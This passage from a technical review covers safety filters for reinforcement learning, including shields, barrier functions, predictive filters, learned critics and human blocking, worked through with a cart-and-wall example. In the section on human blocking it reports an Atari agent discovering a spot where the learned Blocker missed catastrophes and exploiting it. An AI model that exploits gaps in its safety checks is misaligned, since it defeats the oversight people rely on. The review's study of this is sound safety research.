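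Miryoosefi and Jin prove that this needs little more data than the exploration alone, both for problems small enough to list every state and for larger ones with a simple linear structure. Their theorems don't extend to neural networks, and PPO isn't a reward-free solver. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* by Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), uses ordinary algorithms but has to run them again for each new set of weights. Neither method protects the agent while it learns, and reward-free exploration is about the worst case for safety because it aims to visit everything the agent can reach.

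#### Paying for exploration with saved reward

Conservative exploration assumes that the user already has an acceptable baseline policy. It requires that, throughout training, total reward never falls below a set share of what the baseline would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 100 a day and the share is 90%. If the robot runs the baseline for nine days, it earns 900, which is 90% of what the baseline would earn in ten days. The robot may then try a new policy on the tenth day, even if that policy might earn nothing.

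*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turns this accounting into a general method. It calculates how much surplus reward the baseline must build up, then lets an existing learner use that surplus to explore. The proofs cover only learners that keep explicit upper and lower estimates of each choice's value, in small or specially structured problems. PPO keeps no such estimates, but a PPO user could still apply the worst-case version, as in the example, by assuming that every exploratory day earns nothing. Training would be slow, because PPO learns from its own policy's data and would get that data only one day in ten.

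The savings are also measured in earnings, while many safety requirements are about other things, such as avoiding injuries. After nine good days of deliveries, the rule lets the robot lose the tenth day's earnings, even if it loses them by hitting a cyclist.

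## Filtering actions with a model of the system

Retraining makes dangerous actions less likely, but the policy can still choose one. A safety filter can block that action whichever algorithm trained the policy, so it is the closest thing to a general wrapper for ordinary algorithms. The filters in this section use a model to predict the result of an action, so they require knowledge of how the machine moves. Some other filters use a classifier learned from data instead.

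### States with a way out

A filter has to act before failure becomes inevitable. When a cart is speeding towards a wall, a crash becomes inevitable well before the cart reaches the wall. The filter therefore needs a safe set, meaning a set of states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure indefinitely. From every state in the set, at least one available action keeps the system in the set. Control engineers call a set with this property control invariant.

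The filter then accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues write this check as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the filter can verify action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A small safe set is therefore as sound as a large one, although it leaves the policy fewer actions to choose from.

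### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is moving at 4 m/s towards a wall 8 m away. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and it chooses a new action every 0.5 s. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². To check this action, the filter assumes that the cart accelerates for one step and then brakes as hard as it can.

- During the step, the cart travels 2.25 m and reaches 5 m/s.
- Braking from 5 m/s takes another 6.25 m.
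- The cart therefore needs 8.5 m, and the filter refuses the action.

For speed v, braking B, step length T and proposed acceleration a, the distance needed is

$$D(a) = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

The filter now has to choose another action. Replacement substitutes an action from a trusted source, here full braking, which stops the cart after 4 m. Projection looks for the verified action closest to the proposal:

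$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \; \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat{a}) = 1$$

For the cart, this means solving D(a) = 8, which gives an acceleration of about 1.63 m/s². (A real filter would keep some distance from the wall.)

Masking removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. If the policy picks actions at random, the mask sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1. The table compares the methods for a cart with three possible actions and a policy that would accelerate with a probability of 60%.

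| | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Coast | Brake at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a filter | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Replacement with braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Replacement with a random verified action | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Projection | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Masking | 0% | 75% | 25% |

All four filters are equally safe here, but they produce different behaviour. Projection stays closest to the action the policy proposed. With continuous actions, this leaves the cart at 4.8 m/s with 5.8 m to go, exactly its stopping distance, so from then on the only verified action is full braking. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row likewise quickly left the agent with very few verified actions. Replacement leaves more verified actions. After one step of braking, the cart is moving at 3 m/s with 6.25 m to go, and even full acceleration would pass the filter. A policy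 that always proposes accelerating would therefore make the cart brake, accelerate and brake again, which is safe but unpleasant for a passenger.

Replacement and projection need only the policy's output, while masking also needs its probabilities or value estimates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO and DQN both have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, so masking is simple when there are only a few discrete actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the range of actions to fit inside the verified range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the cart, the resulting range would be −1.63 to 1.63 m/s², which excludes full braking.

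### Shields from temporal logic

The stopping-distance formula works because a cart on a straight track is easy to analyse. For rules about order and timing, engineers can compute a shield from a formal specification and a finite model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

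The computation first turns the rules into a small state machine that records, for example, how long the valve has been open. It then combines this machine with the model of the water level to make a game with 602 states, in which the agent controls the valve and an opponent chooses the flows within their limits. Solving the game shows which valve settings are safe in each state, whatever the opponent does.

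The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. A check covering only the next second would let the valve open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to solve such a game, using a delivery drone on a grid:

1. Mark every cell where the drone would hit a building.
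2. Mark every other cell where, whichever way the drone flies, some gust of wind could carry it into a marked cell.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no new cells.

The unmarked cells are the safe set. In each of them, the shield allows every action that keeps the drone among unmarked cells in any wind. This computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game can be enormous because every extra variable multiplies the number of states.

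Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety can make the model much smaller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) built shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model has about 10⁵⁰ states, because any combination of dots may remain. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and without them the model has about 10¹² states. Even then, they had to consider each ghost separately and look only ten steps ahead, and the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. With one ghost in a small maze, the shielded agent won 84% of its training games. In larger mazes, it won 7% with three ghosts and none with four, because a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the ghosts from encircling it.

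These shields also use probabilities, because with several ghosts there may be no action safe against everything the ghosts could do. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk of failure within the horizon is low enough, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. This assumption makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a task with four decisions, where a risky action fails 10% of the time and a safe alternative never fails. A shield with a limit of 10% allows the risky action at every decision, because the agent could always choose the safe alternative from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a 34% chance of failing. The article accepts this drawback because a shield that counted past risks would be harder to compute and would block actions because of dangers the agent had already escaped.

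### Control barrier functions

Most robots have continuous positions and speeds, which don't fit naturally into a finite game. A control barrier function b describes the safe set with a formula instead of a list. Its value b(x) is zero or positive when the state x is inside the set and negative when x is outside. For the cart, a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 4 m/s and 8 m from the wall, it equals 8 − 4 = 4 m.

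The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink. In a simple version of the condition given by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, it requires

$$b(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\kappa)\, b(x_{\text{now}})$$

and selects the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the cart may use up in one step. With κ = 1, the filter again allows 1.63 m/s². With κ = 0.5, it must preserve a margin of 2 m, and the most it allows is coasting. A lower κ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

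The check takes little computation because it looks only one step ahead. In continuous time, if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest acceptable action is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Finding b is harder. Suppose an engineer used only the distance to the wall as b. With κ = 0.5, the filter would accept full acceleration, since the cart would still be 5.75 m from the wall one step later. But the cart would then be moving at 5 m/s and need 6.25 m to stop, so it could no longer avoid a crash.

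According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), engineers obtain barrier functions from expert knowledge or from numerical methods such as sum-of-squares optimisation. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the work of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles add to the difficulty. A valid function may also describe only part of the largest safe set, in which case the filter blocks some harmless actions.

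### Filters that plan a route to safety

A predictive safety filter avoids describing the whole safe set. The engineer supplies only a small terminal set, where a simple controller is known to keep the system safe forever. For the cart, this could be "at rest, anywhere before the wall". At each step, the filter searches for a plan of N actions that ends in the terminal set and whose first action $a_0$ is as close as possible to the policy's proposal:

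$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_0 - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad g(s_i, a_i) \le 0, \quad s_N \in \mathcal{S}_f$$

Here f is the model, g contains the limits on states and actions, and $\mathcal{S}_f$ is the terminal set. The cart carries out only $a_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the search fails, the cart follows the rest of the last successful plan, which still leads to safety as long as the model is right.

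The horizon N affects how cautious the filter is. Each step of full braking reduces the cart's speed by 1 m/s. With six steps, the filter allows the same 1.63 m/s² as before. With five, it lets the cart coast for the first step but not accelerate, and with four, the cart has to brake immediately. With three, the filter cannot find a plan that stops the cart, although a cart 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s is in no danger. A longer horizon removes this unnecessary caution but makes the search larger.

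The search is a quadratic program if the model and the limits are linear. For nonlinear systems it is harder, and a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make the projection problem unsolvable. Partly for this reason, they don't recommend projection unless the user already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller. They also know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move, because a place where it is safe to stop now may not be safe in ten seconds.

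Model predictive shielding is a simpler relative of this method. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback policy, instead of searching for a plan. If the simulation ends safely, the filter accepts the action, and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The first calculation for the cart, one step of acceleration followed by full braking, was this kind of check. Osbert Bastani's version is the only method that Krasowski and colleagues mark as deployment-only, so it suits a user with a finished policy. If the fallback policy has a limited range of maneuvers, the filter blocks more actions than a full search would. With a fallback that can only brake, for example, it will never accept an action that requires swerving afterward.

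### Reachability analysis

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It starts with the failure states and works backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable, much like the drone calculation but for continuous motion. The result is a value function, which *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives as

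$$V(x) = \sup_{u} \; \inf_{t} \; \ell(x_t)$$

In this formula, ℓ measures the distance from failure, and V is the closest the system comes to failure under the best possible controls u. For the cart, V is the distance left after full braking, which is 4 m, so the value function and the barrier function are the same here.

A controller that never allowed V to fall would be far too cautious. The cart would have to brake fully and immediately, because even coasting for one step reduces the margin from 4 m to 2 m. Engineers usually let the policy act freely while V is well above zero and switch to the safest action near the boundary. The calculation can also include an opponent that chooses the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest gust within a stated limit.

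For most systems, no formula for V exists, so a computer has to calculate it on a grid. With 100 points per state variable, the cart's distance and speed need 10,000 values. A system with four variables needs 100 million, and one with six needs a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables. Even a drone confined to a vertical plane has six: two for position, two for speed, one for tilt and one for the rate of tilting. They therefore had to use a different method for the drone, which finds a large safe set but not necessarily the largest.

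Set-based reachability works forwards from the proposed action, computing a region that contains every state the system could reach, allowing for uncertainty in the model and the starting state. The filter accepts the action if this region lies inside the safe set. The method scales much better because the amount of computation usually grows polynomially with the number of state variables, but it can only represent regions with particular shapes. It has protected a small physical racing car and simulated drones. The engineer must also supply a safe set or a fallback manoeuvre, because the predicted motion has to end somewhere safe.

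| Method | What the engineer supplies | Work before use | Work at each step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Formal rules and a finite model | Solving a game backwards | Looking up the allowed actions | Number of states |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid function b | Finding and checking b | A small one-step optimisation | Finding b |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion, limits and a terminal set | Little | Planning several steps ahead | Time, and moving obstacles |
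| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations of motion, failure states and limits on disturbances | Solving for V on a grid | Looking up V | About four state variables |

### Wrapping the environment

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) put the filter in a wrapper around the environment. When the agent proposes an action, the wrapper runs an object detector on the camera image to find anything that matters for safety, then checks the action. If the action fails, the wrapper replaces it with one chosen at random from those that pass. The original environment then carries out the approved action, and the agent receives the next image and the reward as usual. The agent's code doesn't refer to the filter.

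Their check comes from a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In their example of a vehicle approaching an obstacle at distance d, it is the inequality

$$2B(d - \varepsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv)$$

where ε is an allowance for errors in the measured position. With ε at 0, the cart's figures give 32 on the left and 34 on the right, so the action fails, just as it did when the cart needed 8.5 m. Unlike a grid calculation, the proof covers every speed and distance and any number of steps. But someone has to write a model that the prover can handle. In three of their four test environments, Hunt and colleagues used models that other researchers had already verified.

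Learning theory carries over because the wrapped environment is itself a Markov decision process. If $\mathcal{A}_s$ is the set of actions that pass the check in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ after proposing action a becomes

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}_s \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_s|}\displaystyle\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_s} P(s' \mid s,a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

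The reward changes in the same way. An algorithm proven to converge on Markov decision processes therefore still converges in the wrapped environment. Hunt and colleagues also show that the best policy in the wrapped environment is the best safe policy in the original one.

The shield's rule for correcting actions has to stay the same throughout training, or the agent would be learning in an environment that keeps changing. If the shield has a memory, the agent may also need to see it. An agent running the water tank can't predict what the valve will do unless it knows how long ago the valve last moved, so the user may have to add that time as an input to the network. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield that corrects actions after the agent chooses them also works with a fixed policy, which needs no information about the shield.

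In the four environments, plain PPO took a median of 3,733 to 13,983 unsafe actions during training, over at least four runs. With the wrapper, it took none. The result supports the theory, but the scenes were simple two-dimensional graphics in which a detector could learn each object from a single picture. The method's assumptions include an accurate position for every relevant object, a correct model of how those objects move, and at least one safe action in every reachable state. Hunt and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild and reasonable for most practical systems, which seems optimistic for a delivery robot.

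### What the user has to supply

Every filter described here needs a conformant model, correct state estimates, a fallback policy and enough time to compute. A fault in any of these can cause an accident even if the filter's mathematics is correct.

A conformant model, which covers everything the real system might do that affects safety, can be much simpler than reality as long as any inaccuracies are on the cautious side. Suppose the cart's brakes are worn and give only 1.5 m/s², while the filter still assumes 2 m/s². With the projected acceleration of 1.63 m/s², the cart needs about 9.9 m to stop, so it hits the wall at roughly 2.4 m/s. Replacement does better at first, because a cart that brakes immediately would stop after 5.3 m. But the filter keeps using the wrong braking figure, so if the policy asks to accelerate at every step, the filter allows it on the third. The cart then needs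 4.1 m to stop and has only 3.25 m left.

The remedy is to build the filter for the worst brakes the cart might have. A filter designed for braking at 1.5 m/s² allows an acceleration of only 0.45 m/s², which keeps the cart safe whether its brakes are worn or good. The drawback is that the cart drives more slowly even when its brakes are good.

Engineers can't easily tell whether a model is cautious enough. They can check that it covers all the behaviour they have recorded, but *Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors don't prove a model valid. A cart that has driven gently for months may have matched its model perfectly without ever braking at full force. A monitor that compares predictions with events would detect an error in the model's braking only when the cart first braked hard. By then, the cart in the projection example would need 7.7 m to stop and have only 5.8 m left.

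Shields have a similar weakness. Alshiekh and colleagues construct the game so that any event the model rules out counts as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that match the model. After such an event, the construction no longer requires the shield to block any action. A user should therefore treat a mismatch as an alarm and hand control to the fallback policy.

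The model must also accept the policy's actions as inputs. This is easy if a PPO policy outputs motor commands, but vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, may output waypoints or code instead. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) identifies this mismatch as an obstacle to using safety filters with these models, because the filters' equations are written in terms of control inputs.

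The filter needs accurate state estimates because it checks actions against the situation its sensors measure. If the sensors can misplace the wall by half a metre, the filter has to treat 8 m as 7.5 m, and the largest acceleration it allows falls from 1.63 to about 1.25 m/s². Delay has the same effect, because an image that is 0.1 s old shows the cart 0.4 m further from the wall than it is. Published tests can avoid this problem by taking the state directly from a simulator. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth from the simulator's internal state, which would not be available on a real submarine.

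The fallback policy has to work from every state in which the filter might use it. Braking is enough for the cart, and a drone might land. The choice is less obvious for a robot arm carrying a dangerous object. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four options: holding still, retreating from the hazard, trying a fixed list of alternatives, and projecting the command onto the nearest acceptable one. If the projection fails, the arm holds still. A two-legged robot in mid-stride would need a different fallback, because it would fall over if it held still.

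Sometimes no fallback can prevent harm, because another person or machine causes it. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the safety requirement so that it doesn't cover collisions the agent couldn't have avoided. A delivery robot that is standing still when a cyclist rides into it would then count as safe. Without a concession like this, the robot could rarely leave the depot, because its model would have to account for a cyclist swerving into it at any moment.

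*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a filter's corrections can also push a robot into situations its training demonstrations didn't cover. The policy may then propose worse actions, so the filter has to intervene again.

Finally, the filter has to finish before the next action is due. The cart allows half a second, but many robots need a new command every few milliseconds. Looking up a value takes almost no time, and checking a list of discrete actions takes time proportional to its length. A predictive filter needs the most computation, and its solving time can vary from step to step. The user needs to know the longest time it can take, not the average, and must have a backup plan ready in case the answer comes late. If the cart coasts for an extra half-second while waiting, it uses 2 m of its 4 m margin.

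## Filtering actions without a model

People who train a policy with PPO or SAC usually have no verified equations for their machine, since neither algorithm requires them. Their filter therefore has to learn about danger from data or from human judgement. The number of accidents needed to gather that data depends on what the filter has to learn.

### Predicting one reading at a time

Some limits apply to quantities that sensors already measure and that change smoothly, such as the temperature in a data centre. For these, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a safety layer, which predicts only the next reading of each quantity. A small neural network g learns how strongly each part of the action affects the reading. If c(s) is the present reading and a is the proposed action, the prediction is

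$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the closest action that respects a limit C has a simple formula:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^{\top} a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right), \qquad \tilde{a} = a - \lambda\, g(s)$$

Suppose a server room is at 24 °C and the limit is 25 °C. The action sets the extra computing load and fan speed. The network's output is (2, −1), so a unit of load adds 2 °C and a unit of fan speed removes 1 °C. The policy proposes (1.5, 0.5), which would heat the room to 26.5 °C. The formula gives λ = 1.5/5 = 0.3 and a corrected action of (0.9, 0.8), which brings the room to exactly 25 °C.

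The correction takes three lines of code and works with any algorithm that outputs continuous actions. It assumes that only one limit matters at a time, because correcting for one limit could violate another.

Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then attached the layer to DDPG. On four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries, the agent broke no limits in any of ten runs. Penalties for approaching the boundaries failed at every setting they tried. When each training episode repeated a single random action, the network predicted more accurately but the filter protected less well. So for a user with years of repetitive logs, a low prediction error does not show that the filter will work well.

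The layer looks only one step ahead, so for anything with momentum it has the same weakness as a barrier function based only on the distance to the wall. To compensate, Dalal and colleagues set the limits a little inside the real boundaries, which was enough for their spaceship. For the cart, the margin would have to cover the whole stopping distance.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns how the whole machine moves. Several neural networks predict the change in every state variable as a linear function of the action. The filter then applies a control barrier function to the predicted state, with a safety margin based on the noise the networks predict. The user still has to write the barrier function, which is easy for a constraint such as a speed limit.

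CAPSULE trains its networks on a million recorded steps, as many as the agent later takes in training. On three simulated running robots with speed limits, over five runs each, CAPSULE still broke the limit, but less often than three constraint-aware algorithms whose cost limit was zero. The paper refers to hard constraint satisfaction, but the filter may relax the constraint when it finds no acceptable action. Its margin also averages the noise levels the networks predict and does not account for how much their predictions disagree, although disagreement is the best warning that the robot is in a situation missing from the data.

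### Predicting failure itself

Many harms have no reading that climbs towards a limit. A robot has fallen over or it hasn't. A safety critic is a network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs much as DQN trains its value estimates, with a failure signal I in place of the reward:

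$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\,\right]$$

The indicator I is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. SQRL samples several actions from the policy, discards those with an estimate above a threshold ε, and picks from the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

In a simulated world where a stumbling agent can cross a narrow bridge between lava pits or walk around them, the agent took the detour with a threshold of ε = 0.05 and the bridge with ε = 0.2. But ε is hard to interpret as a probability because the discount factor γ shrinks the score of later failures. With γ at 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 16 steps scores only 0.185, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the action that leads to it.

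Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic on an easier task where failures were acceptable, then used it to filter actions while the agent learned a harder one. With SQRL, a simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as with plain SAC. The filter doesn't account for all of this difference, because SQRL also adds the critic's estimate to SAC's objective.

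After rejecting an action, an agent needs another one to take. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy to minimise the critic's risk estimate, and this policy takes over whenever the main policy proposes something too risky. Unlike the trusted fallback policies in the previous section, this recovery policy is learned and can fail. In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot steering around obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high, with three runs per method.

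In most of these tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the robot still failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor instead, which makes sense if the supervisor has time to respond.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how much harder it is to choose a safe action than to notice danger. In simulated manipulation tasks, a vision-language-action model proposed 16 short action sequences at each decision, and learned critics rated their risk. Bolla measured the probability that a critic rates an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across all situations, this probability was 0.78 to 0.86. A critic that could not see the proposed actions did just as well, so these results mostly reflected how dangerous the situation was.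 When the critics compared the 16 proposals within a single situation, the probability was only 0.55 to 0.56.

These critics had little chance to learn the difference between safe and unsafe proposals, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both, and all came from one policy. More varied data might help, but until someone shows that it does, a learned critic looks more useful for deciding when to intervene than for choosing the replacement action.

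### People who block actions

A person can supply the judgement that a critic lacks. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play slowed-down Atari games for 4.5 hours and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophic actions, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones.

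They estimate the human time needed as

$$\text{time} = \text{time per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}$$

In *Pong*, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The untrained agent attempted one every 166 observations, and the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting the examples would take about four and a half hours. A trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number would take 110 days.

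The better a finished policy already behaves, the longer someone has to watch it before a blocker has enough examples to learn from. One solution is to collect the examples from an agent that makes more mistakes. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues attached the same Blocker to other agents, including a version of DQN and an agent they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone, and it stopped every catastrophe.

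*Road Runner* was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the approaching death. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without any oversight, the rate was 0.005. A frozen policy would not learn to exploit such gaps, although it could still reach one by chance.

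The approach also requires that the task be slow enough for a person to step in and that a last-moment correction can prevent the harm. *UniIntervene++* (2026) aims to reduce the human labour by using an agent that learns when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person ready to take over if the agent fails.

### A learned filter for a humanoid

Searching for an acceptable action at every step becomes slow when a robot has dozens of joints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) limits each search to a fixed number of steps and uses a learned fallback if it finds none. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by training another network to correct the action directly.

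FAITH's critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best from then on. Harm is a number h(s), such as how far any part of the robot has entered a protected area, and it is positive when the requirement is broken:

$$Q(s,a) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}$$

A backup actor learns which action minimises Q. The filter network receives the policy's proposal a and outputs a corrected action ã. Its training minimises

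$$\|\tilde{a} - a\|^2 + w \max\big(0,\; Q(s,\tilde{a}) + \delta\big)$$

where δ is a safety margin and w is a large weight. If the proposal is safe, the best correction is none at all. If every action is unsafe, the second term pushes the filter towards the least harmful one.

The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas that represented people. Falling over did not count as a violation. The table compares FAITH with a barrier function that treats the robot as a moving point, at two levels of caution, over 4,096 episodes.

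| Filter | Walking: safe episodes / return | After a push: safe episodes / return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% / 2,428 | 21.53% / 123 |
| Barrier function, most cautious | 99.95% / 2,094 | 84.52% / 116 |
| Barrier function, less cautious | 99.71% / 2,362 | 78.56% / 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% / 2,365 | 85.45% / 80 |

In walking tests, FAITH had about two unsafe episodes in 4,096 and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The less cautious barrier function earned almost the same return with about twelve unsafe episodes, so a crude model did nearly as well. After a push, FAITH's lead of one percentage point over the cautious barrier function could be due to chance. FAITH earned a lower return there because the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical humanoid, but report no safety statistics for it.

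FAITH's critic is better suited than SQRL's to reusing a filter with a new policy. SQRL's critic predicts what will happen if the current policy continues behind the filter, so its estimates can become wrong when someone replaces the policy. FAITH's critic assumes the best possible behaviour after the action, whichever policy proposed it. When Zhang and colleagues froze a trained filter and trained a new PPO policy behind it, the policy remained safe in every test episode of a car-circling task.

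### Where the failures come from

A critic needs examples of failure to learn from. On a real machine, the filter is supposed to prevent failures, so those examples have to come from another source.

SQRL and FAITH collect failures in simulators, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damaging hardware. The critic therefore also learns the simulator's errors. In the MANIGUARD tests described earlier, violation rates in simulation were almost useless for predicting violation rates on the physical arm.

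Thananjeyan and colleagues staged failures to collect data. They steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle, or added noise to an arm's movements when it was close enough to knock over a block. The block task used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse with no such data. Staging failures is reasonable when the accident is a toppled block, but nobody can stage collisions with cyclists. Old logs are safer to use, but the logs of a well-run machine contain few failures.

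Human blocking avoids the problem more neatly, because the classifier learns from catastrophic actions that the agent attempted and a person blocked. This requires human labour but causes no damage, as long as the person never misses one.

Filters that predict a measured reading need fewer failures to learn from than other filters do. An engineer can set a conservative temperature cap while collecting data and hand control to a backup system whenever the room reaches it. The network still learns how load and fan speed affect temperature, and if the response is smooth, what it learns also applies to slightly hotter rooms. This is a strong reason to prefer a safety layer to a critic when a harm can be tied to a measured reading.

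An effective filter prevents the failures it needs to learn from. FAITH therefore keeps old unsafe steps in memory and sometimes lets the backup actor take over during training, so that the critic can learn from the results. Without these takeovers, the share of safe episodes on a simple braking task fell from 100% to an average of 84% and varied widely between training runs.

### What remains of the guarantee

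A model-based filter's guarantee depends on verifying every action in sequence, and a single wrong estimate from a neural network can break it. The theorem for SQRL assumes, among other things, that the critic is exactly right and that its training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. Srinivasan and colleagues say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. Zhang and colleagues apply a theorem from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) to a perfect filter and state that the theorem doesn't cover their learned one.

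Calibration can provide a weaker, statistical guarantee. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) start with a learned estimate of how close the system will come to failure if a learned fallback takes over. They run the fallback from a sample of states and record how much the estimate overstated the distance from failure in each. With 99 states and a permitted error rate of 5%, they take the 95th smallest of these errors and subtract it from every future estimate. If that error is 0.4 m, the filter treats a predicted margin of 0.3 m as −0.1 m and switches to the fallback.

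For a new state of the same kind, the corrected estimate has at least a 95% chance of not being too optimistic. But the corrected filter intervenes earlier, so the system visits different states from those in the sample. Tabbara and colleagues therefore calibrate a second time, on complete runs of the final system, to bound the probability that a run ends in failure. This bound holds only while the starting conditions match those of the calibration runs. The method also has to predict the next state and try out the fallback, including in cases where the fallback fails, so in practice it needs a simulator.

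*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the correction while the system operates. After each step, the method compares the critic's forecast with its updated estimate. If the forecast was too optimistic by more than the current correction, the filter becomes more cautious. Otherwise, it gradually becomes less cautious. In the long run, the share of such errors settles at the level the user chose. With a target of 5% and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the paper's bound allows up to 70 errors in the first 1,000 steps.

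In two simulated driving tasks, the filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But the guarantee concerns how well the critic's estimates agree with its later ones, not actual safety. If the critic fails to account for a cyclist both before and after a step, the method records no error.

### Policies that nobody can inspect

Someone who buys a trained policy may have no access to its weights or training data. A filter that uses only the situation and the proposed action can still screen out unsafe actions, as the Blocker did for agents it had not been trained on. Bolla needed nothing from the policy except several proposed actions. With an exact copy of the simulator to predict their effects, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points for three vision-language-action models on the main benchmarks. The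 filter isn't ready for a real robot. Whenever the first proposal looked unsafe, the calculation took 5 to 8 seconds, while the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second. On one set of tasks, a typical error of 3 mm in the positions of objects removed 70% of the benefit.

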